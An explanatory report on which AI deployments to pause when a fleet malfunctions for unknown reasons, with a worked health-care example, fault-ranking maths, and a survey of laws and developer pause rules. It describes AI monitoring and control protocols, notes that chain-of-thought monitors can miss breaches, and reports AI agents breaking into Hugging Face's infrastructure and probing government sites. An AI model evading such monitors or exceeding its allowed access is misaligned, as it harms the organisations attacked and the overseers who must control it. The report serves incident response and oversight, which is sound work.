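# Which AI deployments to pause first when the cause of a malfunction is unknown

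## The decision and an example fleet

Organisations that run many AI systems sometimes find several of them misbehaving at once without knowing why. They then have to decide which systems to stop, in what order, and whether to include any that still look healthy. This is a problem of incident response, the work of limiting damage when a technical system fails. Engineers, regulators and manufacturers face similar decisions when a cloud service goes down, an aircraft type develops a fault or a product turns out to be dangerous. AI makes the decision harder in two ways. Faults are difficult to reproduce because a model that gives a harmful answer today may give a different one to the same prompt tomorrow, as Microsoft points out in its guidance on AI incidents. Seemingly unrelated systems also often depend on the same few models.

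### Deployments and fleets

A deployment is one AI system in use for one purpose. It consists of a model (the trained network that produces text or decisions), its instructions, tools and permissions, and the computers that host it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) lists much the same parts for agents, the AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions: a language model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. A deployment can also contain more than one model. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and found that 59% of the agents in production or in pilots coordinated several models.

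A fleet is all the deployments that one organisation runs or answers for. The US government's published inventory of its own AI use gives an idea of how large a fleet can get. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the total at 3,611 use cases, and Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) calculates an average of 211 use cases per large agency. Suppliers build many of these systems. Where agencies gave details, contractors were involved in 72% of the fully deployed use cases, so an agency may answer for a system whose inner workings it has never examined.

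The deployments in a fleet do different jobs but often share underlying technology. The Department of Veterans Affairs alone reported 367 use cases, including a tool that summarises clinical data and a voicebot for its call centres. GovExec counted 102 federal use cases that ran on some version of Microsoft's Copilot. The wider market is similarly concentrated. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found that nearly all relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. Twenty of the 30 supported the Model Context Protocol, a standard for tool connectors, which are the software a model uses to read from other systems or act on them.

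A shared component is anything that two or more deployments depend on, such as a base model, a hosting platform, a tool connector or even a configuration file. Tool connectors deserve more suspicion than they used to, because a faulty one that could once only have fetched the wrong document can now often edit or send it. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classified 177,436 agent tools and found that tools that change something outside the model, for instance by editing files or sending emails, rose from 27% to 65% of use in the 16 months to February 2026.

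Hosting varies within a fleet for practical reasons. Slack, the workplace messaging company, ran models inside a private network on Amazon's cloud so that its data would not leak to the model provider, nor the provider's trained weights to Slack. It then struggled with slow start-up times and scarce Nvidia chips. Such problems can leave a company with models on more than one platform. The platform can matter even when the model is the same. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, serves them on three kinds of hardware, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes how three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded the models' answers. A fleet may also include old versions of a model. One team told Pan and colleagues that it kept an old model running beside the new one because newer models broke its agents' workflows.

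The overlaps make correlated failure possible, meaning that failures occur together more often than they would if they were independent, usually because of a shared cause. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a group of coding agents that share one base model. It treats a bad update to that model as a common shock that degrades every agent's judgement at once, so running more agents does not dilute the loss.

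*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of how insurers might cover AI agents, notes that a single provider maintains several model families with different failure modes, which partly protects against all of its customers failing together. The study also distinguishes correlated losses from failures that emerge when agents interact, such as agents working at cross purposes. These interaction failures can spread through a fleet whose members share no component.

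### Pausing, and what it puts at stake

An organisation pauses a deployment when it stops the deployment's outputs and actions but intends to resume them. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, recounts how the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone on 12 June 2026, a far wider pause than the order required. It restored access in stages, ending on 1 July, after training a filter against the bypass that had prompted the order. Organisations can also pause other work, such as training. OpenAI halted the training of its latest models in September 2026, and Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that it would resume only once it was confident that additional safeguards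 were in place.

A rollback returns a component to an earlier version while the service keeps running. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to its coding product, Claude Code, telling the model to keep its answers short. Broader tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company rolled the instruction back four days after shipping it, according to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. But unlike a pause, a rollback requires a view about which component is to blame. Other measures milder than a pause, such as filters or tighter access, also keep part of the service running.

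Criticality is how serious the consequences are if a deployment does its task wrongly or not at all. Microsoft gives the example that inaccurate medical information is more serious than inaccurate trivia, even when the same model produces both. The federal inventory's "high-impact" label, for AI whose output is the principal basis for an outcome, is a rough version of this idea. Brookings found that 12.3% of use cases carried the label. The definition includes not doing the task at all because switching off a highly critical deployment that doesn't have the fault may be as dangerous as leaving one running that does.

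Blast radius is how many people, systems and records a faulty deployment can affect before someone stops it. Cloud engineers first used the term for conventional services. Slides from a 2024 USENIX conference on reliability describe measuring it in tenants (the customers who share a service) and resources, and working from each way a service can fail to the worst result. For agents, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines it as what one mistake can reach before new authorisation is needed. That reach depends on the agent's credentials, file permissions, network routes and tools. An instruction in the prompt to leave a database alone does not reduce it if the agent still holds the password.

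A deployment can rank high on one property and low on the other. A tool that summarises one patient's notes at a time has high criticality but, for any single error, a small blast radius. A coding agent that mostly makes trivial edits has low criticality, but its blast radius is large if it holds credentials for every server the company owns. Both properties affect the harm rate, which is the expected harm per hour if a deployment has the fault and is left running.

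The opposing consideration is the pause cost, which is the expected loss per hour while a deployment is paused. It includes the work that goes undone and any harm from the fallback, such as mistakes by tired staff copying records by hand. The fallback is whatever does the work in the meantime, whether people, an older system or another model.

### Why the order matters

Pausing a deployment takes time and work, so a responder can't pause the whole fleet at once. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of how attackers can exploit AI agents, isolating a single agent involves revoking its credentials, blocking its outgoing network traffic, freezing its queues and taking a snapshot of its working environment, while preserving the logs and memory that investigators will need. A small team facing six deployments will therefore pause them in some order, even if nobody has chosen one.

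The controls may also be cruder than the responder would like. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they studied, and none for four agents that operate autonomously. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. These counts come from public documents, so some products may have better controls than their makers describe.

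The timing of a stop matters as well as its precision, because a stop at the source does not undo what other systems have already taken from it. *Airlock* (2026) tested different stops on a smart-home service in which one agent produced a faulty schedule and an assistant read it and acted on it. Blocking the schedule at its source worked if the alert came before the assistant had read it, but let through 13 unwanted commands per run if the alert came afterwards. Stopping the whole team of agents protected the lamps but also shut down the assistant. Blocking every command to the devices also cut off an unrelated automation agent that was working properly. Lamps are a low-stakes test, but the same problem arises wherever one system acts on another's output.

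How long a pause must last depends on how long diagnosis takes, which can range from minutes to weeks. A pause that is only a nuisance at first could become ruinous if it lasts for weeks. On 14 December 2025, a network routing error made several Claude models partly unavailable; Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025) records full recovery after 78 minutes. When Claude Code's quality declined in spring 2026, Anthropic began investigating in early March and resolved the last of three causes on 20 April. One cause was a bug in how the system cleared old reasoning from sessions left idle for over an hour. It should have done this once, but did it again at every later turn, leaving the model to work without a record of its reasons. Two unrelated experiments hid the bug from Anthropic's testers, and finding it took more than a week.

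### Three states of knowledge

A responder's sensible options depend on how much they know about the cause. When a team knows which component is faulty, it can list the deployments that depend on that component. In the routing error of December 2025, engineers quickly found the misconfiguration and reverted it, and they had no reason to disturb anything that did not rely on that route.

When only suspects are known, the team has a shortlist of possible causes but not enough evidence to single one out. The failing deployments may share a few components, or someone may have changed something shortly before the trouble began. Anthropic could narrow its search in the Claude Code case because it confirmed early that its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the models, was unaffected. This suggested that the cause was in the products built on top.

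When nothing is known about the cause, the team can see the damage but has no shortlist. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, was in this position in July 2026, when agents broke into its infrastructure. Perez relates that it detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing the source, and that OpenAI traced the agents to its own tests four days later. Defending against someone else's agents is simpler than choosing among one's own, but the case shows that a team can contain an incident before it can explain it. Microsoft recommends stopping the ongoing harm and investigating in parallel.

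Waiting to be certain of the cause before pausing anything is a poor rule, because certainty may never arrive. The three Claude Code changes affected different users on different dates, and together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. A team that found one of them and declared the cause known would have been wrong. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the log of an earlier incident, also refers to root causes in the plural. Microsoft warns that an investigation may narrow the contributing factors without isolating one defect, and advises responders to say what they know and what they only suspect.

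### Six deployments, two of them failing

The example fleet belongs to an invented health-care company with clinics, a customer service line and a supply warehouse. It has six deployments, each with one job: summarising clinical notes for doctors, paying suppliers, writing and changing the company's software, answering customers' questions, searching internal documents, and directing goods through the warehouse. The company uses two base models, M1 and M2, and two hosting platforms, P1 and P2. It is also partway through replacing its tool connector, so three deployments use the new version and three use the old.

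One morning the payments agent and the coding agent begin to misbehave. The other four appear to work normally.

| Deployment | Base model | Hosting platform | Tool connector | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical note summariser | M1 | P1 | Old | Appears healthy |
| Payments agent | M1 | P2 | New | Misbehaving |
| Coding agent with write access | M1 | P2 | New | Misbehaving |
| Customer chat | M2 | P1 | New | Appears healthy |
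| Internal search | M2 | P1 | Old | Appears healthy |
| Warehouse router | M2 | P2 | Old | Appears healthy |

The company does not know the cause, but it suspects three components. Both failing agents use model M1, platform P2 and the new connector, so comparing the agents with each other cannot show which component is at fault. The rest of the fleet does not immediately settle the question either, because each suspect component is also used by exactly one deployment that appears healthy. The clinical note summariser uses M1, the warehouse router uses P2, and customer chat uses the new connector. Any of these three deployments might have the fault without having shown it yet. Internal search uses none of the suspect components.

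Pausing only the two failing agents would leave all three suspects in service elsewhere. Pausing all six deployments would stop the doctors' summaries, the customer line and the warehouse's routing at once, along with a search tool that nobody has reason to suspect. The company could instead pause the failing agents and also one or two of the deployments that still look healthy, but it would have to decide which ones to pause and which to stop first.

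## Who may order a pause, and on what evidence

Several people may have a say over the health-care company's two failing agents. The finance department might own the payments agent and the software team the coding agent, while outside suppliers run model M1 and platform P2. Unless the company has decided beforehand who can pause another department's agent, its staff will argue about that during the incident. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the safety frameworks of five leading AI developers also sometimes lack "clear decision authority".

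Even if everyone is allowed to stop a system, no one may do it. Perez recounts how a man fell and became trapped at the bottom of a Massachusetts subway escalator in February 2026. Passengers passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button, though any of them could have, and he died ten days later. A company should therefore name someone on each shift who must decide whether to order a pause, and give that person the authority to pause any deployment in the fleet.

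### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also tried to measure how often people stop AI systems that do harm. He took 1,480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, and used 80 of them to develop his coding rules. Two language models from rival companies, Claude and Codex, then coded the other 1,400 separately. For each incident they recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez dropped incidents where AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213. In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system.

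Only 32 of the 241 stops came from a technical cutoff inside the system. Companies and other private bodies carried out 76, for instance by withdrawing a product. Government agencies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and the remaining 34 were cutoffs by platforms or cloud providers.

The incidents that nobody stopped matter more to a responder. In 340 of them, someone could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but nobody had the legal authority to require it (506 incidents) or the technology to carry it out (126). For agents, however, the technology was what was missing in 30 of 35 incidents. A company that runs agents may have a duty officer with the authority to pause them but no working control for doing so.

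The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A quiet pause that prevents harm is unlikely to appear in a database of harms, and Perez did not count withdrawals that came after the harm was complete. The two models agreed about 80% of the time on what had stopped the system, but only about 60% of the time on feasibility. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed five. He also treated deepfakes and similar content as a gap in legal authority, which inflates that category if the real obstacle is technical. The study shows that people seldom interrupt the harms that get reported, but not how often organisations stop failing systems in general.

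### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

The duty officer also needs to know how much evidence is enough to order a pause. A policy that requires proof of a fault may leave a faulty system running, because that proof may never come.

OpenAI adopted the opposite default for much of its research after its agents broke into Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) describes the procedure. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at each token (a small unit of text) it produces and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's tool use, any available reasoning and its sequence of actions. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams with a top-priority alert. The teams have 30 minutes to "conclusively determine" that the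 alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Suspicious activity can still continue for more than half an hour, because OpenAI aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a concern, and the teams' 30 minutes are added to that. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports the same two periods.

The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. Staff do not have to know what went wrong, or even whether anything did. If the payments agent set off such an alert at 9:00, the company would pause it by 9:30 unless someone could explain the suspicious payments. Under a policy that required proof of a fault, the agent would keep paying suppliers until engineers found the defect, which could take a long time, as it did with Claude Code.

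In September OpenAI proposed extending this burden to cases where no alarm has sounded. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a developer should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI presents the full version of this documentation, a comprehensive argument like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries, as a goal.

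A false alarm does little harm under the 30-minute rule if staff can clear it in time. Otherwise, it leads to a pause that lasts until they settle the doubt. Suppose a company gets ten such alerts a month, nine of them false, and its staff clear six of the false ones within the limit. If each of the other three leads to a four-hour pause, the company loses 12 hours of service a month to false alarms, as well as the staff's time. Whether that loss is justified depends on how much harm the one real alert prevents. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate, so outsiders cannot make this calculation for its rule. It does estimate that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Frequent false alarms would also make tired staff more likely to dismiss alerts they have not understood, which is presumably why OpenAI asks for a conclusive answer.

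Other organisations should be careful about applying the rule to a whole fleet. OpenAI requires this monitoring when models above a certain capability use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, and whenever its Astra model runs with tools. Stalling a training run delays the company's work and costs it money, but doesn't interrupt patient care. The same default would suit the health-care company's payments agent, since suppliers can usually wait a few hours. It suits the clinical note summariser less well because doctors may make mistakes without the summaries.

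The 30-minute rule also requires an alert about the activity in question. Customer chat uses the suspect tool connector but has set off no alert, so the rule would leave it running. The lack of an alert does not prove much, because monitors read a model's "chain of thought", its written reasoning. Fortune notes that this reasoning does not always reflect what the model is doing, so monitors could miss a breach and the 30-minute period would not start.

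### What developers promise about models already in use

Most AI developers' frameworks concern the earlier decision of whether to develop or release a model at all. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit, though this does not oblige it to do so. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, commits the company to delay development and deployment "as needed" in two of three scenarios about its competitors. Perez found nothing in it about a model that is already running.

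OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar gap. If a model reaches the "Critical" capability level, OpenAI commits to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards, but this commitment does not determine what happens to a model that customers are already using. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covers deployed models. Its section on incidents describes a plan for rating their severity and containing them, but includes no rule on when to halt a model.

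Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company assesses risks before and after deployment, and prepares a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold for a dangerous capability. But the only remedy Perez found for an unacceptable remaining risk is to withhold the model, a decision the company makes before release.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has the clearest provision for pausing a running system. Under its framework of 30 June 2026, the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if leaving it running would materially and unjustifiably increase a risk (xAI, 2026). The shutdown would last until xAI had developed a more targeted response. This provision is useful when the cause is unknown because xAI can act without a diagnosis, but "may" also leaves it free to do nothing.

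Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is firmer. If the company identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it "will pause development and deployment" until its methods improve. The wording does not make clear whether pausing deployment means withdrawing a model from existing customers or only holding back the next release.

None of these provisions specifies which of several running models to stop first. The closest example of such an order is OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in, which in effect started with the runs that could do the most widespread damage. OpenAI paused the research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then reviewed each workload separately before letting it resume.

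Perez concluded in October 2026 that none of the four corporate frameworks he examined requires a developer to build the capacity to interrupt a running model. His evidence does not support the same conclusion about all frontier developers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) had already counted twelve companies with published policies. Perez left out xAI's framework, which had been in effect for three months, and he assessed Microsoft by a general standard from 2022 instead of the company's framework for frontier models.

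OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, covers research, internal deployment and external deployment. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes how OpenAI automatically halts training if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. At least one developer therefore has specific arrangements for halting running models, but both apply to research. For a model that already serves customers, xAI's permissive clause remains the most explicit of the provisions described here.

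### What the law requires

Perez surveyed forty statutes, international agreements, technical standards and company frameworks, and found binding requirements to stop an AI system or service in only seven. Three of the seven apply to a system in operation: the EU AI Act, a Korean law from before the current AI boom, and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. The survey leaves out laws on particular activities, such as vehicle codes, so it understates some regulators' powers.

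The EU AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The main duties to stop a system apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan.

| Article | Who acts | Trigger | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(e) | Provider | Designing the system | Include a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a safe state |
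| 20 | Provider | Reason to think the system breaches the Act | Correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, and inform deployers |
| 26(5) | Deployer | Reason to think that use according to the instructions may present a risk | Suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authority |
| 73 | Provider | A serious incident | Report within 15 days, 10 if someone has died, or 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
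| 79 | National authority | A system that presents a risk and breaches the Act | Order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most, and step in if the operator does not |

Most of these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 under the Act's original timetable, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 14, 20 and 26. They would then apply by December 2027 at the latest for most listed uses, and by August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A company should check which date now applies to each of its systems.

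Article 26(5) is the most relevant to a responder. A deployer needs only a reason to think there may be a risk, so it does not have to identify the cause before suspending use. In that respect the article resembles OpenAI's rule, though it sets no 30-minute limit. Perez objects that the deployer judges for itself whether the trigger applies, often with no independent way to examine the model. He also points out that no public authority can use the stop button that Article 14 requires, and that nobody has to confirm that a system has stopped.

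The Act treats general-purpose models, such as the fictional M1, separately. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall one. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice also agree to withdraw or recall a model if necessary when they judge its systemic risks unacceptable. At the health-care company, a withdrawal of M1 would stop the note summariser, the payments agent and the coding agent at the same time, even if staff preferred to pause them in a particular order. Customers of Claude Fable 5 lost access in much the same way in June 2026.

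California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls and this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, but the law does not give that authority the power to halt the model.

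Under Article 60 of Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can require developers, providers or users to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Those ordered to do so must comply unless they have good cause not to. However, the government can only recommend that companies install a shutdown function. Perez doubts that the power would work in an emergency because so many agencies hold it and none has a dedicated organisation to use it. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns the roles more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can order a suspension.

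The United States has no equivalent federal law. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026 with one cosponsor. The House referred it to a subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Congress had not enacted it by early October. The bill would require large developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off access, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these measures after an incident that meets the bill's definition, but the bill does not specify their sequence.

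Even the EU's duties may not cover the deployments that are failing in the example. The Act does not list paying suppliers or writing software as high-risk uses, so Article 26(5) would probably not oblige the company to suspend either agent. The note summariser could fall under the high-risk rules if it counts as a medical device. If the company put its own name on a supplier's high-risk system, or substantially modified it, the company would take on the provider's duties while the supplier still ran the model. The Act requires a provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the technical access needed for compliance, but not on who stops which system in an emergency. The company would have to add that to its contracts, along with an emergency phone number that is staffed at night.

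## Finding what the failing deployments have in common

The duty officer at the health-care company starts with model M1, platform P2 and the new tool connector as suspected causes. In a real incident, the responder has to build that list from complaints and alerts, and by asking around. The work has four steps: check that something is actually wrong, sort the deployments into failing and healthy, tabulate what each one depends on and what has changed recently, and rank the shared components by how well they match the pattern of failures. Agents that are plainly misbehaving can be paused before this work is finished.

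### From complaints to a table

AI systems make mistakes on ordinary days too, so the responder should first compare the complaints with the usual rate. Suppose suppliers normally dispute two payments in every 1,000, and the payments agent has made 500 payments this morning. If suppliers have disputed two of them, there is little to explain, because chance alone would produce two or more disputes about a quarter of the time. Six disputes would need explaining, because chance would produce that many or more on fewer than one such morning in a thousand.

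Two deployments failing together may also be a coincidence, and in a large fleet it often is. If each deployment independently fails on one day in a hundred, a fleet of six will have two or more failures on the same day about once in two years. A fleet of 211, the average that Brookings calculated for large US agencies, will have them on about 62% of days. A large organisation therefore needs more evidence than timing to treat two failures as one incident.

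A shared symptom is better evidence than timing, though one cause can also produce symptoms that look unrelated. For instance, the bug that kept clearing old reasoning in Claude Code made the model forgetful and repetitive, and Anthropic believes it also led to separate complaints that customers were reaching their usage limits too fast. The responder should record each symptom separately and merge them only when there is a reason to.

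The table has one row for each deployment and one column for each kind of component. The columns should cover instructions, credentials, databases and configuration files as well as models, platforms and connectors, and each cell should give the component's version and the date it last changed. Suppliers also make changes, so someone has to ask them what they changed and when.

The healthy deployments matter as much as the failing ones. The company's two failing agents share M1, P2 and the new connector, but they also share the company's login system and internet connection. The responder has reason to look beyond the login system only because the four healthy deployments use it without trouble.

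### Scoring the components

Software engineers have a standard way to turn such a table into a ranking, called spectrum-based fault localisation. They run a set of tests on a program and record which parts of the program each test uses, a record called the "spectrum". *FDG* (2021), a paper on choosing informative tests, explains that a part becomes more suspicious the more often failing tests use it and the less often passing tests do. For a fleet, deployments take the place of tests, and components take the place of program parts.

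The Ochiai score is one of the most widely studied formulas for measuring this suspicion:

score = failing uses of the component ÷ √(all failures × all uses of the component)

A component scores 1 if every failing deployment uses it and no healthy one does, and 0 if no failing deployment uses it. M1 serves the two failing agents and the healthy note summariser, so its score is 2 ÷ √(2 × 3), or 0.82.

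| Component | Failing uses | All uses | Ochiai score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model M1 | 2 | 3 | 0.82 |
| Platform P2 | 2 | 3 | 0.82 |
| New connector | 2 | 3 | 0.82 |
| Login system | 2 | 6 | 0.58 |
| Model M2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Platform P1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Old connector | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The score ranks the login system below the three suspects and gives no support to M2, P1 or the old connector. But it cannot distinguish between the three suspects.

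Abreu, Zoeteweij and van Gemund took the formula from molecular biology and compared it with the scores that existing debugging tools used. *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016), a survey of the field, reports that it did better than other ranking formulas in later experiments. These results are encouraging, but they come from tests on programs, often with faults that researchers planted, and the methods that are best at finding planted faults are not always best at finding real ones. Abreu and colleagues also write in *On the Accuracy of Spectrum-based Fault Localization* that the approach is inherently limited because it has no model of how the system works. The formula counts a warehouse router and a customer chat service as one healthy deployment each, even if one has handled 50 requests since the trouble began and the other 5,000.

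Six deployments also provide very little data compared with the hundreds of tests a program may have. The company could get more by treating each run of an agent as a separate row, since the same agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) describes Famas, a tool that does this for systems of several AI agents. It repeats the failed task many times, then compares which agents and actions appear in the successful and failed runs. Famas outperformed the 12 other methods it was compared with. The company could use something similar on its coding agent in an isolated copy of the software, but it could not reasonably repeat the payments.

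### Breaking the tie with Bayes' rule

The three suspects tie because the Ochiai score leaves out what the company knows about recent changes and about how much weight each healthy deployment should get. Bayes' rule can account for both. For each explanation, it multiplies the probability before looking at the pattern of failures (the prior) by the chance of seeing that pattern if the explanation were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

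The company introduced the new connector this week, patched P2 last week and has not knowingly changed M1 for a month. On that basis, the duty officer gives the connector a prior of 0.60, P2 0.25 and M1 0.15. These priors are judgements, but a company with good incident records could base them on how often each kind of change has caused trouble.

The officer next estimates the chance that each healthy deployment would have shown no malfunction so far if a component it uses were faulty. For customer chat the estimate is 0.1, because its traffic is heavy and a faulty connector would probably have caused a noticeable malfunction by now. For the note summariser it is 0.8, because it has handled few requests and a faulty model could easily have gone unnoticed. For the warehouse router it is 0.5.

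For simplicity, the calculation assumes that exactly one of the three components is at fault, and that the two failing agents would have been equally likely to fail whichever one it was. The failures then give no evidence for one component over another, so the result depends only on the priors and the healthy deployments.

| Suspect | Prior | Healthy user | Chance it would have stayed quiet | Prior × chance | Result |
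|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New connector | 0.60 | Customer chat | 0.1 | 0.060 | 0.20 |
| Model M1 | 0.15 | Note summariser | 0.8 | 0.120 | 0.39 |
| Platform P2 | 0.25 | Warehouse router | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.41 |

The products add up to 0.305, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The connector has gone from the most likely cause to the least likely of the three. A team that blamed the latest change, as teams commonly do, would have rolled back the connector and, on these figures, been wrong four times out of five. M1 and P2 are almost equally likely, so separating them would take a test. The same three figures also help to estimate the risk to the healthy deployments.

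The officer can estimate the chances of staying quiet from the number of requests each deployment has handled. If a fault spoils 1% of requests at random and someone notices every spoiled one, the chance of seeing none in n requests is 0.99 to the power n. This is 0.8 after 22 requests, 0.5 after 69 and 0.1 after about 230. The officer's three figures would be reasonable if the summariser, router and chat service had handled roughly those numbers of requests since the fault began.

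But the result depends heavily on the estimated chance that chat would have had no reported failures if the connector were the cause. At 0.21 or more, the connector would again be the most likely cause. At 0.7, which might be realistic if hardly anyone reads the chat transcripts, the connector's probability would be 0.63. The officer should find out who has been checking the chat service's answers before relying much on the lack of reports.

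The single-cause assumption could also be wrong. The fault may need two of the suspect components together, for example if the new connector sends data in a format that only M1 misreads. No healthy deployment uses more than one of the three suspects, so such a fault would fully explain why none of the four has malfunctioned. If the officer had given combinations a prior of 0.10 and scaled the other priors down, the probability of a combination would have risen to 0.27. Combinations have caused real incidents. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing had found nothing wrong, but the instruction did damage in combination with other changes to the prompt.

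The company can give the whole table to a language model other than M1 and ask where to look, but the model's stated confidence should not replace the probabilities in the table. *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* (Henry, Pradhan and Choukir, 2026) studied models that diagnose Wi-Fi faults from recorded network traffic. Combining several draft diagnoses into one made the answers considerably more accurate. The models' stated confidence was not a useful guide to accuracy, because it was exactly 0.95 in 74 of 104 test cases and accuracy did not rise steadily with it.

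### Anthropic's three overlapping bugs

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes a case in which the single-cause assumption was badly wrong. In August 2025, the company ran its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and customers reached them through Anthropic's own API, Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. Some users began complaining of worse answers early that month. Anthropic could not at first tell these complaints from the usual ones. It opened an investigation only when they became more frequent and persistent late in the month, and eventually found three bugs.

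| Bug | Began | Models affected | What went wrong | First fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 4 September |
| Misconfigured TPU servers | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| Compiler bug on TPUs | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 | The model sometimes lost its most probable next word | 4 September |

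The routing error at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers accidentally sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. It was also "sticky", meaning that a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too. Some customers therefore had repeated problems while others saw nothing unusual, and their reports contradicted each other. Stickiness also makes the simple formula for the chance of a deployment showing no failures unreliable, because misrouted requests arrive in clumps and a deployment can handle hundreds of correctly routed requests before it receives a misrouted one.

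The same error affected the three services at very different rates. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock but affected fewer than four requests in a million on Vertex AI. A table with only the labels "failing" and "healthy" would almost certainly have listed Vertex AI as healthy, even though it had the fault.

The compiler bug was the hardest to diagnose. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip, and this one contained an old flaw in a shortcut for finding the most probable words. In December 2024 Anthropic had added a workaround for what looked like a separate problem, which happened to hide the flaw. Anthropic removed the workaround in August 2025 because its engineers believed they had fixed the underlying cause. After that, whether the bug appeared depended on which operations had run before it, and even on whether debugging tools were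 switched on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Several other things made detection slow. Anthropic's standard tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, so they could not examine many of the bad answers. The company also had no good way to match complaints with recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the traffic change, nobody immediately connected the two.

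The first public explanation was incomplete. On 9 September Anthropic announced that it had found and resolved two issues. Three days later it added that the second had also affected Opus 3, and the full postmortem on 17 September described three bugs. Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there anyway.

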